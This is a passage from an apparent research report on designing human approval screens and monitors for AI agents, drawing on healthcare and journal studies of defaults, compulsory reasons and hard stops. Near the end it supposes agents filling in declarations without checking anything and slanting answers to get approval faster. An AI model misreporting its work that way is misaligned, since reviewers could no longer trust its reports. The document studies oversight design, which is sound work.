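Hospitals have tried changing their software to influence doctors without interrupting them. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of 24 such changes. All nine changes to a default setting improved care. Showing doctors what a test or scan cost was less reliable and reduced orders in two of four cases.

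In one study, a hospital wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a transfusion. When the software selected the test by default, the share of transfusions followed by an order rose from 7.0% to 59.4%. It fell to 7.5% after the hospital reversed the change, which is good evidence that the default caused the increase. Most of the other evidence is weaker. Raban and colleagues judged only one of the 18 studies to be at low risk of bias, and hospitals may be less likely to publish failures.

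A default can strongly affect decisions because people don't have to think about it, so the company needs to choose one that does little harm when it is wrong. For a deletion request with no named backup, the default could be to send it back to the agent. A reviewer who accepted the default in a hurry would then cause a short delay instead of a permanent loss.

### Showing the key fact

Few people open the hidden details in a warning. In the 2013 browser data, people clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody opened "Technical Details" in Firefox's. Chrome showed the specific error in its main text, and override rates ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox showed the error only in its final pop-up, where people continued 78% to 88% of the time whatever the error was. Other differences between the browsers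 may have contributed, but the pattern suggests people are more likely to use a fact if they see it before they decide.

Changing a warning's appearance can also slow habituation, as the phone app experiment by Vance and colleagues showed. But Chrome's redesigned warning stayed effective for months without changing, probably because most users saw at most one a month. Varying the appearance is therefore more useful for a reviewer who sees dozens of warnings a day. The part that changes should be the important one, such as the name of the table the agent wants to delete from, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it in a new layout each time.

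The requester's own explanation needs more care, because approval rates vary with its tone. Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025), in *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, collected about 3,600 different texts in which websites explain why they want access to a camera, location or similar feature. They compared these texts with Chrome's records of what users decided. Requests with any explanation, even one with a negative tone, were approved more often than requests without one. Approval rates were about 18 percentage points higher for texts with a positive tone and 8 points higher for neutral ones. Requests were approved less often when the explanation used consequences to encourage users to agree.

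These are correlations, and websites with friendly explanations may have better reasons for asking. Still, an AI agent can produce a friendly explanation for any request. An approval screen should therefore first show the facts the software has recorded, then the agent's reason, labeled as the agent's own claim.

### Four approval screens for AI agents

The most direct test of these ideas on AI agents is the November 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues. Volunteers had to notice problems such as an agent being about to send an auditor raw invoices instead of summary totals. Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four screens to make 12 decisions. Hossain and colleagues do not say they assigned the screens at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

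The four screens were as follows:

- The conventional screen gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added the exact tool, file and recipient.
- The log screen added the user's original instructions and a list of every earlier step in time order.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the result of the action.

The ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below it, the file's history appears next to the exact action awaiting approval. Directly above the buttons, one statement connects the two: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The facts come from software that tracks the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account. The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer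 still has to compare it with the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

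Unlike the Chrome redesign, the richer screens were associated with better understanding as well as safer decisions. Giving people more facts accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals, cutting the rate from 55.0% to 32.5%. The benefit of rearranging those facts is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger probably helps, but it may make no difference.

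The ledger was about five seconds faster per decision than the log, though the difference was only just statistically reliable. Both screens took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt, and people found them much more demanding. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

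Half of the requests in the study were malicious, so its results would look different at a company where only 1% are harmful. If reviewers there made errors at the same rates, then in every 1,000 requests they would stop 4 or 5 of the 10 harmful ones and refuse about 80 harmless ones with the conventional screen. With the ledger, they would stop 7 or 8 and refuse about 140. At the study's median times, 1,000 decisions would take about nine hours with the ledger and four and a half with the conventional screen. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, since they would rarely see a harmful one. The extra time is easier to justify if the company uses the ledger only for risky requests.

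### "Unknown" as a separate verdict

The ledger relies on a monitoring program that compares each action with the user's instructions. Hossain and colleagues also tested this program as an automatic block, with no human reviewers. They ran two agents, built on small open models, through 120 malicious tasks each. The first agent caused unsafe effects in 52 tasks (43.3%) when the system approved everything, and in 6 (5.0%) when the program could block actions. The second agent's total fell from 58 to 7. With the block on, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

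These tasks were variations on only 24 attacks, and the program had a complete record of what the agents did. Many companies' records would have gaps, for example because a tool doesn't report which files it reads.

The program returns "allowed" or "violation" only if it has enough evidence to decide. Otherwise it returns "unknown". In a separate test on 120 violations, it identified 107, wrongly returned "allowed" for 7 and returned "unknown" for 6.

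In these tests, the block stopped unknown actions as well as violations. As a result, when the researchers removed part of the record, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%, compared with at least 83% with the complete record. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown actions to a person instead, with a statement of what evidence is missing. They have not tested how well people would decide these cases.

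When the program did not compare actions with the user's own instructions, it caught only 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. Showing the reviewer which instruction an action might break is much better than a general warning that the action is "sensitive."

### The missing answer on the approval screen

In the database example, the agent wants to delete the phone-number column and has not answered whether the company can undo the change. A poor warning would read "Safety declaration incomplete. Continue?" The reviewer would have to work out which answer is missing and whether it matters. A better screen could look like this:

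| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| The developer's instruction | "Tidy up the customer records" |
| The action | Delete the phone-number column from the production database |
| What is unknown | Whether the company can recover the numbers. The agent left this question blank. |
| Why it matters | Without a working backup, the numbers are gone for good. |
| What would settle it | The name and time of a backup that includes the customer table, and a successful test restore |
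| Main button | Send back to find a backup |
| Smaller link | Approve as a permanent deletion |

The screen shows the gap without requiring a click because so few people open extra details. If the reviewer presses the prominent button, the agent only has to do a quick retry. The link text describes what the reviewer would be accepting, which a label like "Continue" would not.

"Unknown" should not look like "no". If the software has confirmed that no backup exists, the screen should state that the deletion is permanent. If the answer is still unknown, the reviewer needs to see why, because the next step depends on it:

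- If the agent left the question blank, it should look for a backup.
- If the agent looked and found nothing, a database administrator may know of a backup that it can't see.
- If the software could not reach the backup system, someone should repair the connection before anyone decides.

Nobody has tested this screen, and the reviewer can still click the smaller link without reading. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best screen approved about one in four unsafe requests, even though half the requests they saw were unsafe.

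## What changes when a written statement becomes compulsory

A reviewer can click "Approve as a permanent deletion" without reading anything above it. The company could require the reviewer to type a reason first, or refuse the request until the agent fills in the missing answer. Either way, it would be assuming that having to write something down makes people and agents more careful.

Hospitals and scientific journals have also made written statements compulsory many times, but studies of the results measure different things. Some count how often the statement appears. Others check whether it is true, or whether people then prescribe, operate or publish any differently. A requirement can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. The company could have a backup named on every deletion request, find that half of those backups leave out the customer table, and lose as much data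 as before.

### Justifying an antibiotic

The best evidence that a written reason can change behavior comes from US primary care, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't cure. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices to different combinations of three measures for 18 months.

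One measure was called "accountable justification". When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, a prompt asked for a written reason and explained that it would appear in the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would show "no justification given". Clinicians who canceled the order did not need to give a reason. This was a soft requirement because clinicians could still prescribe without giving a reason, although colleagues could see that they had done so.

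In practices that used the justification prompt, unnecessary antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. In the control practices it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, so more than half of the improvement would probably have happened without the prompt. All the clinicians had received some education about antibiotics and knew that researchers were watching their prescriptions. Meeker and colleagues estimated that the prompt itself reduced unnecessary prescribing by about 7 percentage points.

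A smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, could not detect even that. Prescribing for the same kind of infection dropped from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the drop was not significantly linked to the justification prompt or to either of the other measures. Everyone in the pilot had completed an educational module beforehand, and with prescribing so low, a prompt had little left to improve.

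The effect also faded once the prompts stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* describes a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Over the next 12 months, prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from about 14% to 12% in the control clinics, narrowing the gap from about 8 points to about 2. (The follow-up's starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final ones.) Prescribing rose less, from 4.8% to 6.3%, among clinicians who had instead received regular comparisons with their peers. The prompt apparently worked as a repeated reminder, not by teaching a lasting habit, so a company that saw good results from compulsory reasons should not expect to keep them after dropping the requirement.

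### The same demand without an effect

Another randomized trial found no benefit from requiring a response. Taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with common painkillers such as ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 hospital clinicians to one of two alerts about this combination. The control group saw a commercial alert that needed no response. The other group's alert made the prescriber pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

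The researchers hoped that clinicians would not reorder the drug after seeing the alert. That happened after 25% of the alerts that demanded a response and 28% of those that did not. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since its margin of error runs from about 31% lower odds of an inappropriate order to more than double. But it gives no sign that making prescribers respond improved anything. (The team also tested a near-total block, in Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*.)

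The two demands were similar, but only the antibiotic prompt worked, perhaps because of differences in audience and in the decisions themselves. The prompt warned clinicians that others would see their reason, or its absence, in the patient's record, while the warfarin alert apparently had no such audience. The decisions also differed. An antibiotic for a cold is almost never right, and a clinician trying to justify one may realize there is no good reason to give. Some patients do need both warfarin and a painkiller, so a prescriber who already has a reason can enter it and carry on. Neither trial tested these factors separately, so their relative importance remains a guess.

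### What people write when they have to write something

Records of compulsory override reasons show that people may put little into them. At 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, prescribers had to select a reason before overriding an alert about a potentially serious drug interaction. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. A physician and a pharmacist judged 68% of them appropriate, and the researchers then checked the stated reasons for those overrides against the patients' charts.

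| Reason given for an appropriate override | Cases | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 35.5% |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 60% |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 80.8% |

The first two reasons are promises, and the third is a claim about the past. Prescribers may well have meant to order the blood test when they clicked, but the software let the prescription through immediately and nothing forced them to follow up. The sample included only the prescribers who overrode most often, so others may keep their promises more often.

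A missing explanation didn't mean a bad decision. Prescribers chose "other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of those cases. In 70 of the 80, Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before.

The reasons were even less informative at two hospitals in Riyadh. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides there. Physicians had to select a reason from a menu, but in 37.7% of cases they chose the option "no overridden reason selected". In another 43.4% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the override took place. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of the comments were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

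Yet when two clinical pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides from these hospitals, they judged 79.5% appropriate. Most physicians seem to have made a reasonable decision and then entered whatever let them proceed. In an approval workflow, poor reasons are therefore weak evidence of poor approvals, and a compulsory field can add a step to every override while giving the company almost no information.

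### A checklist that nobody compared with the paper

Scientific journals have tried compulsory statements to get better information from authors. The ARRIVE guidelines list the details that a paper on animal research should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups and chose the number of animals. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but this has had little effect on what authors report.

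Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a stronger approach at the journal PLOS ONE. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to two groups. In one, the journal told authors that their manuscript could not advance until they completed a checklist giving the page where they reported each item. The other went through the journal's usual process. Neither the authors nor the peer reviewers knew about the experiment.

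Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 had the completed checklist the journal had asked for. But no accepted paper in either group reported everything in the guidelines. The typical paper met 39.5% of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8% without it. The only one of the 38 items that clearly improved was the description of how the animals were kept, which 74.1% of papers included with the checklist and 52.1% without it.

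Some of the more important items may have improved a little. With the checklist, 41.5% of papers stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% without it, though Hair and colleagues did not formally test this difference. About 19% of papers in each group reported whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment. Papers in the checklist group took longer to reach an academic editor, a median of 13 days instead of 9.

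The journal threatened to hold up manuscripts without a checklist, but let them proceed if authors still sent none after a second request. The requirement looked hard to authors but was soft in practice. The result probably arose because nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the papers, so an author could enter a page number without adding anything to that page. The failure to enforce the requirement can't explain the result, because papers with a completed checklist did no better than the group as a whole.

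Checking the papers would have taken real work, since the trained assessors who scored them for the trial disagreed widely on some questions and on one agreed no more often than by chance. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter lists of only the most important items. They also cite ten Nature journals where reporting improved more than at comparable journals after they began requiring a checklist at the first revision.

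A checklist that researchers fill in when they submit a paper comes too late to change the experiment. If they didn't randomize their animals, at best they will disclose that on the form. In an approval workflow, the agent fills in the declaration before it deletes anything, so the declaration can still affect what it does.

### Saying where the data is

Data sharing is a much more encouraging example. In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) looked for the data behind papers that all used the same genetics program, which kept the type of data similar across journals. They sorted the journals by data-sharing policy.

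| Journal's policy on archiving data | Papers | Data found online |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 88 | 3 (3%) |
| Recommends it | 89 | 10 (11%) |
| Requires it | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Requires it, plus a statement of where the data is | 35 | 34 (97%) |

The small advantage of recommending over having no policy could be due to chance. PLOS ONE's policy at the time was more than 1,000 words long, but the researchers found data for only 6 of its 51 papers. The large increase came when journals required authors to share data, and especially when they also required a written statement. The statement had to name the database and usually give the accession number, the code that identifies the dataset there. An editor or reader can look up that code in a minute, which they can't do with a general assurance that the data is available.

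The researchers could not assign policies to journals at random, and the journals that adopted strict ones may already have had more cooperative authors. A comparison over time reduces this concern. In three of the journals, none of the 27 eligible papers from 2010, before the requirement, had archived data, compared with 13 of 23 afterwards. The evidence that the statement itself had an effect is weaker, because each of the two strictest policies covers only two journals. The journals that asked for a statement may also have pursued missing data more firmly. Most of the papers in the top group came from *Molecular Ecology*, where Vines worked in the editorial office.

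PLOS soon followed. Its editors announced in *Data Access for the Open Access Literature* (Bloom, Ganley and Winker, 2014) that every submission from March 2014 would need a data availability statement.

Not every dataset that is online can be reused. Roche, Kruuk and colleagues (2015), in *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution*, examined 100 datasets from journals with strong archiving policies and found that 56% were incomplete and 64% were archived in a way that partly or entirely prevented reuse. These were different kinds of data from those in the genetics study and often harder to document. Even so, a requirement can get every file online and still fail to make about half of them useful.

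### Registering a clinical trial

In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register clinical trials publicly as a condition of publication. Researchers must name the primary outcome, the main result the trial will measure, when they register, so that they can't choose whichever result looks best after running the trial.

Registration rose immediately. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reported that the number of trials on the US registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months. Accuracy lagged behind. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials and judged that fewer than half had been adequately registered. Among the adequately registered trials, 31% had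 a published primary outcome that did not match the registered one. Journals could have found these mismatches by checking the registry entry before publishing.

Some evidence suggests that registration changed trial results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 57% found a significant benefit, compared with 8% of 25 trials published later, after registration had become standard for such trials. If registration explains the change, researchers had previously been picking favorable outcomes. But other things also changed over those decades, including the quality of ordinary care, and better ordinary care makes the benefit of a new treatment harder to detect.

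### Ontario's surgical checklist

A form can also be filled in almost everywhere without detectably affecting the people it is meant to protect. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the operating team pause to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. In a study of eight hospitals around the world that introduced it in 2007 and 2008, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

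Ontario then required its hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted it. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could be due to chance.

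The checklist may still be useful, because the margin of error includes a 20% reduction in deaths and three months is a short time for surgical teams to change how they work together. But the hospitals themselves reported how often they used the checklist, and a nurse who ticks the boxes alone after the operation produces the same record as a team that stops and talks. Ontario's requirement could therefore ensure that the checklist was filled in, but not that the team discussed it. The eight hospitals in the original study, by contrast, had volunteered and had trained their teams.

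### Two compulsory forms in hospital software

Two forms for preventing or diagnosing blood clots were compulsory steps in ordering software, but only one was followed by better care.

The less successful form was meant to reduce unnecessary scans. Doctors use CT scans to look for clots in the lungs, which can be fatal, but the scans expose patients to radiation. The Wells score helps doctors decide who needs a scan. Patients get points for factors such as a fast heartbeat or recent surgery, and a higher score means a clot is more likely. *Mandatory assignment of modified wells score before CT angiography for pulmonary embolism* (2016) examined two years of emergency department records for 96,507 adult patients at a hospital that began requiring the score with every scan order.

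After the change, the odds that a patient's recorded score and blood test would justify the scan rose by about 4% a month, which compounds to 60% over a year. But the hospital did not scan significantly fewer people, and the share of scans that found a clot did not significantly change. If doctors had been choosing patients more carefully, a larger share of scans should have found a clot. The researchers think the doctors gradually inflated the scores, even though the software let them order the scan whatever the score was.

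Two items in the Wells score carry the most weight, at three points each, and one of them is the doctor's own opinion that a clot is at least as likely as any other explanation. The study counted a scan as appropriate at four points, so a doctor who already wanted the scan could get three of those points by selecting that item, and the answer would seem honest.

The finding is not settled. Harris, Mehta and colleagues (2017) reported the opposite in *Mandatory Use Of The Wells Score Increases The Positive Yield*. At a single academic medical center, a higher share of scans found a clot when the score was compulsory. Their report is only a conference abstract, and both studies used existing records rather than randomized trials.

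Doctors seem to be more accurate when they copy down a fact. Gupta and Raja (2014), in *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, compared entries in a different compulsory field in orders for the same scan, the result of a d-dimer blood test, with the laboratory's own records. The entry was correct for 90.7% of 1,296 patients. In 4.2% of cases it was wrong in a way that spared the doctor an alert.

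That makes 55 convenient errors out of 121, which looks more like carelessness than widespread cheating, though the researchers did not study the doctors' motives. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*, they suggested that accuracy may never get much above 90% to 95% when clinicians enter data by hand. The obvious remedy is to have the software fetch the number from the laboratory instead of asking the doctor.

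The more successful form, at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, was meant to prevent clots in hospitalized patients. Doctors had to complete a checklist of the patient's risk factors and any reasons to avoid blood thinners. The software then calculated the patient's level of risk and recommended a treatment. Elliott Haut, a trauma surgeon there, and colleagues reported in 2012 on 1,599 trauma patients. The share who received the preventive treatment that guidelines recommend rose from 66.2% to 84.4% after the hospital introduced the form. Preventable harm from clots fell from 1.0% to 0.17%, but those percentages represent only a handful of patients.

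In Medical Xpress' *Preventing deadly blood clots* (2012), Haut said the tool "makes ordering the right thing really easy". Haut also said that many hospitals truthfully say nearly all their patients get some form of clot prevention, but often fail to give patients everything they need. Compliance with a requirement to record "some prevention given" would therefore have been near-perfect before anything improved.

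According to *Lessons from the Johns Hopkins Multi-Disciplinary Venous Thromboembolism (VTE) Prevention Collaborative*, a hospital team from several disciplines had been working on the problem since 2005 and developed the form as part of a wider program. The before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the form's effect from the effect of the attention that came with it.

### Why some requirements worked

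The successes and failures differ in who would see the statement, whether anyone could check it, and what happened once it was complete.

| Compulsory statement | Who used or saw it | How someone could check it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for an antibiotic | Anyone reading the patient's record | Compare it with the diagnosis | Fewer unnecessary prescriptions |
| Reason for overriding the warfarin alert | Apparently nobody in particular | Read the patient's chart | No improvement |
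| Animal research checklist | Nobody compared it with the paper | Turn to the page named | One item of 38 clearly better |
| Location of research data | Editors and readers | Look up the dataset | Data online for 34 of 35 papers |
| Wells score | The ordering software | Hard, since part of it is opinion | Higher scores, no fewer scans |
| Clot risk checklist | Software that recommended a treatment | Compare it with the patient's chart | More patients treated correctly |

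Anyone could have checked the pages that authors named in the animal research checklist, but nobody did, and authors had little reason to correct those pages. The data statement was much quicker to check, and a false one would have embarrassed its author in print.

The clot risk checklist suggests that a statement can also help without an outside reader if filling it in leads directly to the right action. Doctors had to consider the patient's risks, and the software then gave a recommendation they could order immediately. The Wells score also covered risks, but a doctor who had already decided on a scan could fill it in just to get the scan.

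This pattern rests on a few very different cases, and another difference between them could explain it. For example, the successful requirements were mostly small and specific, while the animal research checklist had 38 parts. A trial that used the same form throughout and varied only whether a colleague would read it would be much more convincing than any comparison between antibiotics and genetics data.

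### When an AI agent writes the statement

None of these studies involved AI agents, and some of their lessons apply to agents better than others. Completion rates are less informative for agents than for people. When people leave a field blank, choose "other" or type "CCCC", it is clear that nobody thought about the answer. An agent will usually write a fluent, relevant sentence whether or not it has looked anything up. A company that sees its forms go from 80% to 100% complete has therefore learned only that the software enforces the field. The same is true of the full completion that compulsory directory labels for tools ensure.

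Enforcing the field can remove useful information. In the database example, 200 of the 1,000 requests arrived without a declaration, and 6 of the 10 harmful requests were among them. The blank field made those 6 stand out slightly. If the agent responds to a hard requirement by writing "can be undone" on all 200, the 6 harmful requests will look safer to the reviewer than they did with the field blank.

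Accountability is also harder to carry over to an AI agent. The antibiotic prompt probably worked because clinicians cared what colleagues would think of a feeble excuse in the record. An agent has no such professional reputation, but the person who approves its request does. The company could therefore ask the agent for facts and the reviewer for the reason. A reviewer who approves a permanent deletion might have to write one sentence explaining why the company no longer needs the phone numbers, and the software would send that sentence to the head of sales under the reviewer's name. This is tolerable for a few permanent deletions a month. If every request required an explanation, reviewers would soon type "ok" and the head of sales would stop reading what they wrote.

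Data statements apply most directly to AI agents' approval requests. An agent would give the name and time of a backup, as a paper gives an accession number, and its request would be returned within seconds if it had invented them. The incomplete datasets that Roche and colleagues found are a reason to require a test restore as well.

The company shouldn't ask the agent for facts the software already holds. About 9% of the blood test entries contained errors because doctors had to copy a number the hospital already had. An approval screen can take the backup's date from the backup system and the number of affected rows from the database. The agent then has to explain only what no system records, such as its reason for deleting the column.

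Promises need separate treatment. An agent might write "I will check that the sales reports still work afterwards", as the prescribers in Boston wrote that they would monitor their patients. The agent's session may end before the reports next run, and a later session may have no record of the promise. The company can turn the promise into a condition by having the agent run the reports on a copy of the database first. If the check has to come later, the software can schedule it and alert a person if it fails.

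Doctors apparently inflated Wells scores even when they had no threshold to reach. An agent has a stronger incentive to distort its answers if its requests go through faster when it answers "yes", particularly if its developer trains it on which tasks it finished. Questions that call for an opinion, such as "Is this change low risk?", leave the most room for distortion. The company would do better to ask how many rows the command deletes and apply its own definition of low risk.

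Whether writing a declaration makes an agent more careful probably depends on when the agent writes it. A language model produces each word from the text before it. If the form makes the agent look for a backup before drafting the command, a failed search becomes part of that text, and the agent may choose to rename the column instead of deleting it. If the agent drafts the command first, the declaration can only describe a decision it has already made. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested proposed nothing out of scope once the user's request stated its limits. That fits this account, but the user supplied the statement in those tests. A company could test the idea on its own agent by moving the backup question to the start of the task and counting how often the agent then proposes a deletion it can't undo.

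## Refusing outright: what it prevents and what it costs

Someone who has to give a reason can still go ahead afterwards, but someone who is refused can't go ahead until somebody else agrees. The clearest test of the effects of refusing outright is a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, which ended early because patients were waiting for drugs they needed.

### The warfarin and antibiotic trial

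Patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. When clinicians in the first group ordered both drugs for a patient, they saw a window stating that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past it by entering the prevention of a particular kind of pneumonia as the reason for the order or by phoning the pharmacist. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as the hospitals already did.

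The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%) and 20 of 148 alerts in the comparison group (13.5%). In their trial on warfarin and painkillers, the same team had found no sign that making prescribers enter a reason helped, so the block probably achieved something a compulsory reason would not have.

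But four patients in the block group received a drug late. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought clinicians had probably got distracted partway through the order and never phoned the pharmacist. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six of its planned seven months.

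Both the delays and the high success rate came from clinicians not reordering within ten minutes. The trial's main measure would count this as a success whether the clinician had given up a dangerous order or forgotten to phone about a necessary one. If clinicians facing the block had dropped orders at the comparison group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. The block stopped roughly 85 extra orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many of the 85 would have led to bleeding, which a ten-minute measure can't show. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued that delay was the greater danger for patients who needed the antibiotic, because the drug is the best treatment for some serious infections.

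The ethics board had originally worried that withholding the block from the comparison group might be unethical, because the block seemed so obviously beneficial. Strom concluded that hospitals should reserve such blocks for cases with no acceptable alternative, such as prescribing a pregnant patient an acne drug that causes birth defects. The warfarin pair is less clear-cut. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

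### How often blocks beat warnings

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in hospital software. Among both the studies of clinicians' actions and the studies of outcomes, about four in five or more found an improvement. The review defined a hard stop as an alert that prevents an action or allows it only if a third party agrees, but TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* shows that some of the studies were about compulsory fields, which a clinician can fill in alone.

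Only four of the 32 studies compared a block with a warning. The block did better in three. The fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found that both kinds of alert improved ordering and neither did better. Only one study measured an effect on the delivery of care, which was the money saved by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. None compared how often patients were harmed, so the review doesn't show whether replacing a warning with a block would make patients safer.

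More recent comparisons mostly concern tests for *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea. Some people carry it harmlessly, and a sensitive test is positive for them as well as for people who are ill. If a carrier has diarrhea from a laxative, the positive result may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Many hospitals therefore discourage or block the test for patients who have recently taken laxatives.

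*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, from a 652-bed hospital in New York State that replaced a warning with a complete block. The warning had unusually strong support because, for six months, a physician contacted every clinician who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) examines a block at the University of North Carolina's medical center that a specialist could lift. *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing* (Wang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) follows two small Michigan hospitals that first made clinicians confirm the patient's symptoms and later made them get a specialist's approval to test patients admitted more than three days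 earlier.

| Study | Milder measure | Result | Stricter measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonia and colleagues | Warning | No change in the reported infection rate | Block without exceptions | Lower reported infection rate |
| Doughman and colleagues | Alert | No effect | Block that a specialist can lift | 15.5% fewer tests than a year earlier |
| Wang and colleagues | Compulsory confirmation | 28% fewer tests, then a rise of about 6% a month | Specialist's approval | A further 42% fewer tests |

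The stricter measure did better in all three studies, but none assigned clinicians or patients at random. Each hospital introduced its stricter measure second, after staff had already heard a good deal about unnecessary testing. In Michigan, the pandemic also changed who was in the hospital. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this, and the monthly rise in testing appears only after the adjustment.

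The fall in reported infections may not mean that fewer patients were ill, because US hospitals report positive tests, and a test that the software refuses can't come back positive. Hospitals also face financial penalties for high rates of infections that appear after the third day. In Michigan, infection-control staff eventually asked nurses to collect samples for tests ordered on day three before the deadline passed, so that positive results would not count as hospital-acquired infections.

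Doughman and colleagues checked what happened to 20 patients whose tests the hospital refused. None later received antibiotics for *C. difficile*, and the one who needed a test during the same stay had a negative result. That is reassuring, but a study of 20 patients could easily have missed a problem that affects one in twenty. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* also mentions no reported harm from delayed testing after a block, but staff may not report a delay that nobody connects with the rule.

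*Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* reports a much larger comparison, from a Canadian province's health system. Automatic cancellation prevented 5.3% of the targeted blood tests, and on-screen alerts prevented 1.4%. But the researchers think the gap is probably due to doctors outside hospitals ordering many of the tests on paper, where no alert could appear.

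### Delay, avoidance and pressure to remove the rule

Powers and colleagues found side effects in 11 of their 32 studies. The most obvious is delay, which affects justified requests as well as mistaken ones. At the North Carolina hospital, specialists reviewed 53 requests for tests outside the guidelines and approved 33, so in their judgment the block had delayed more justified tests than unjustified ones.

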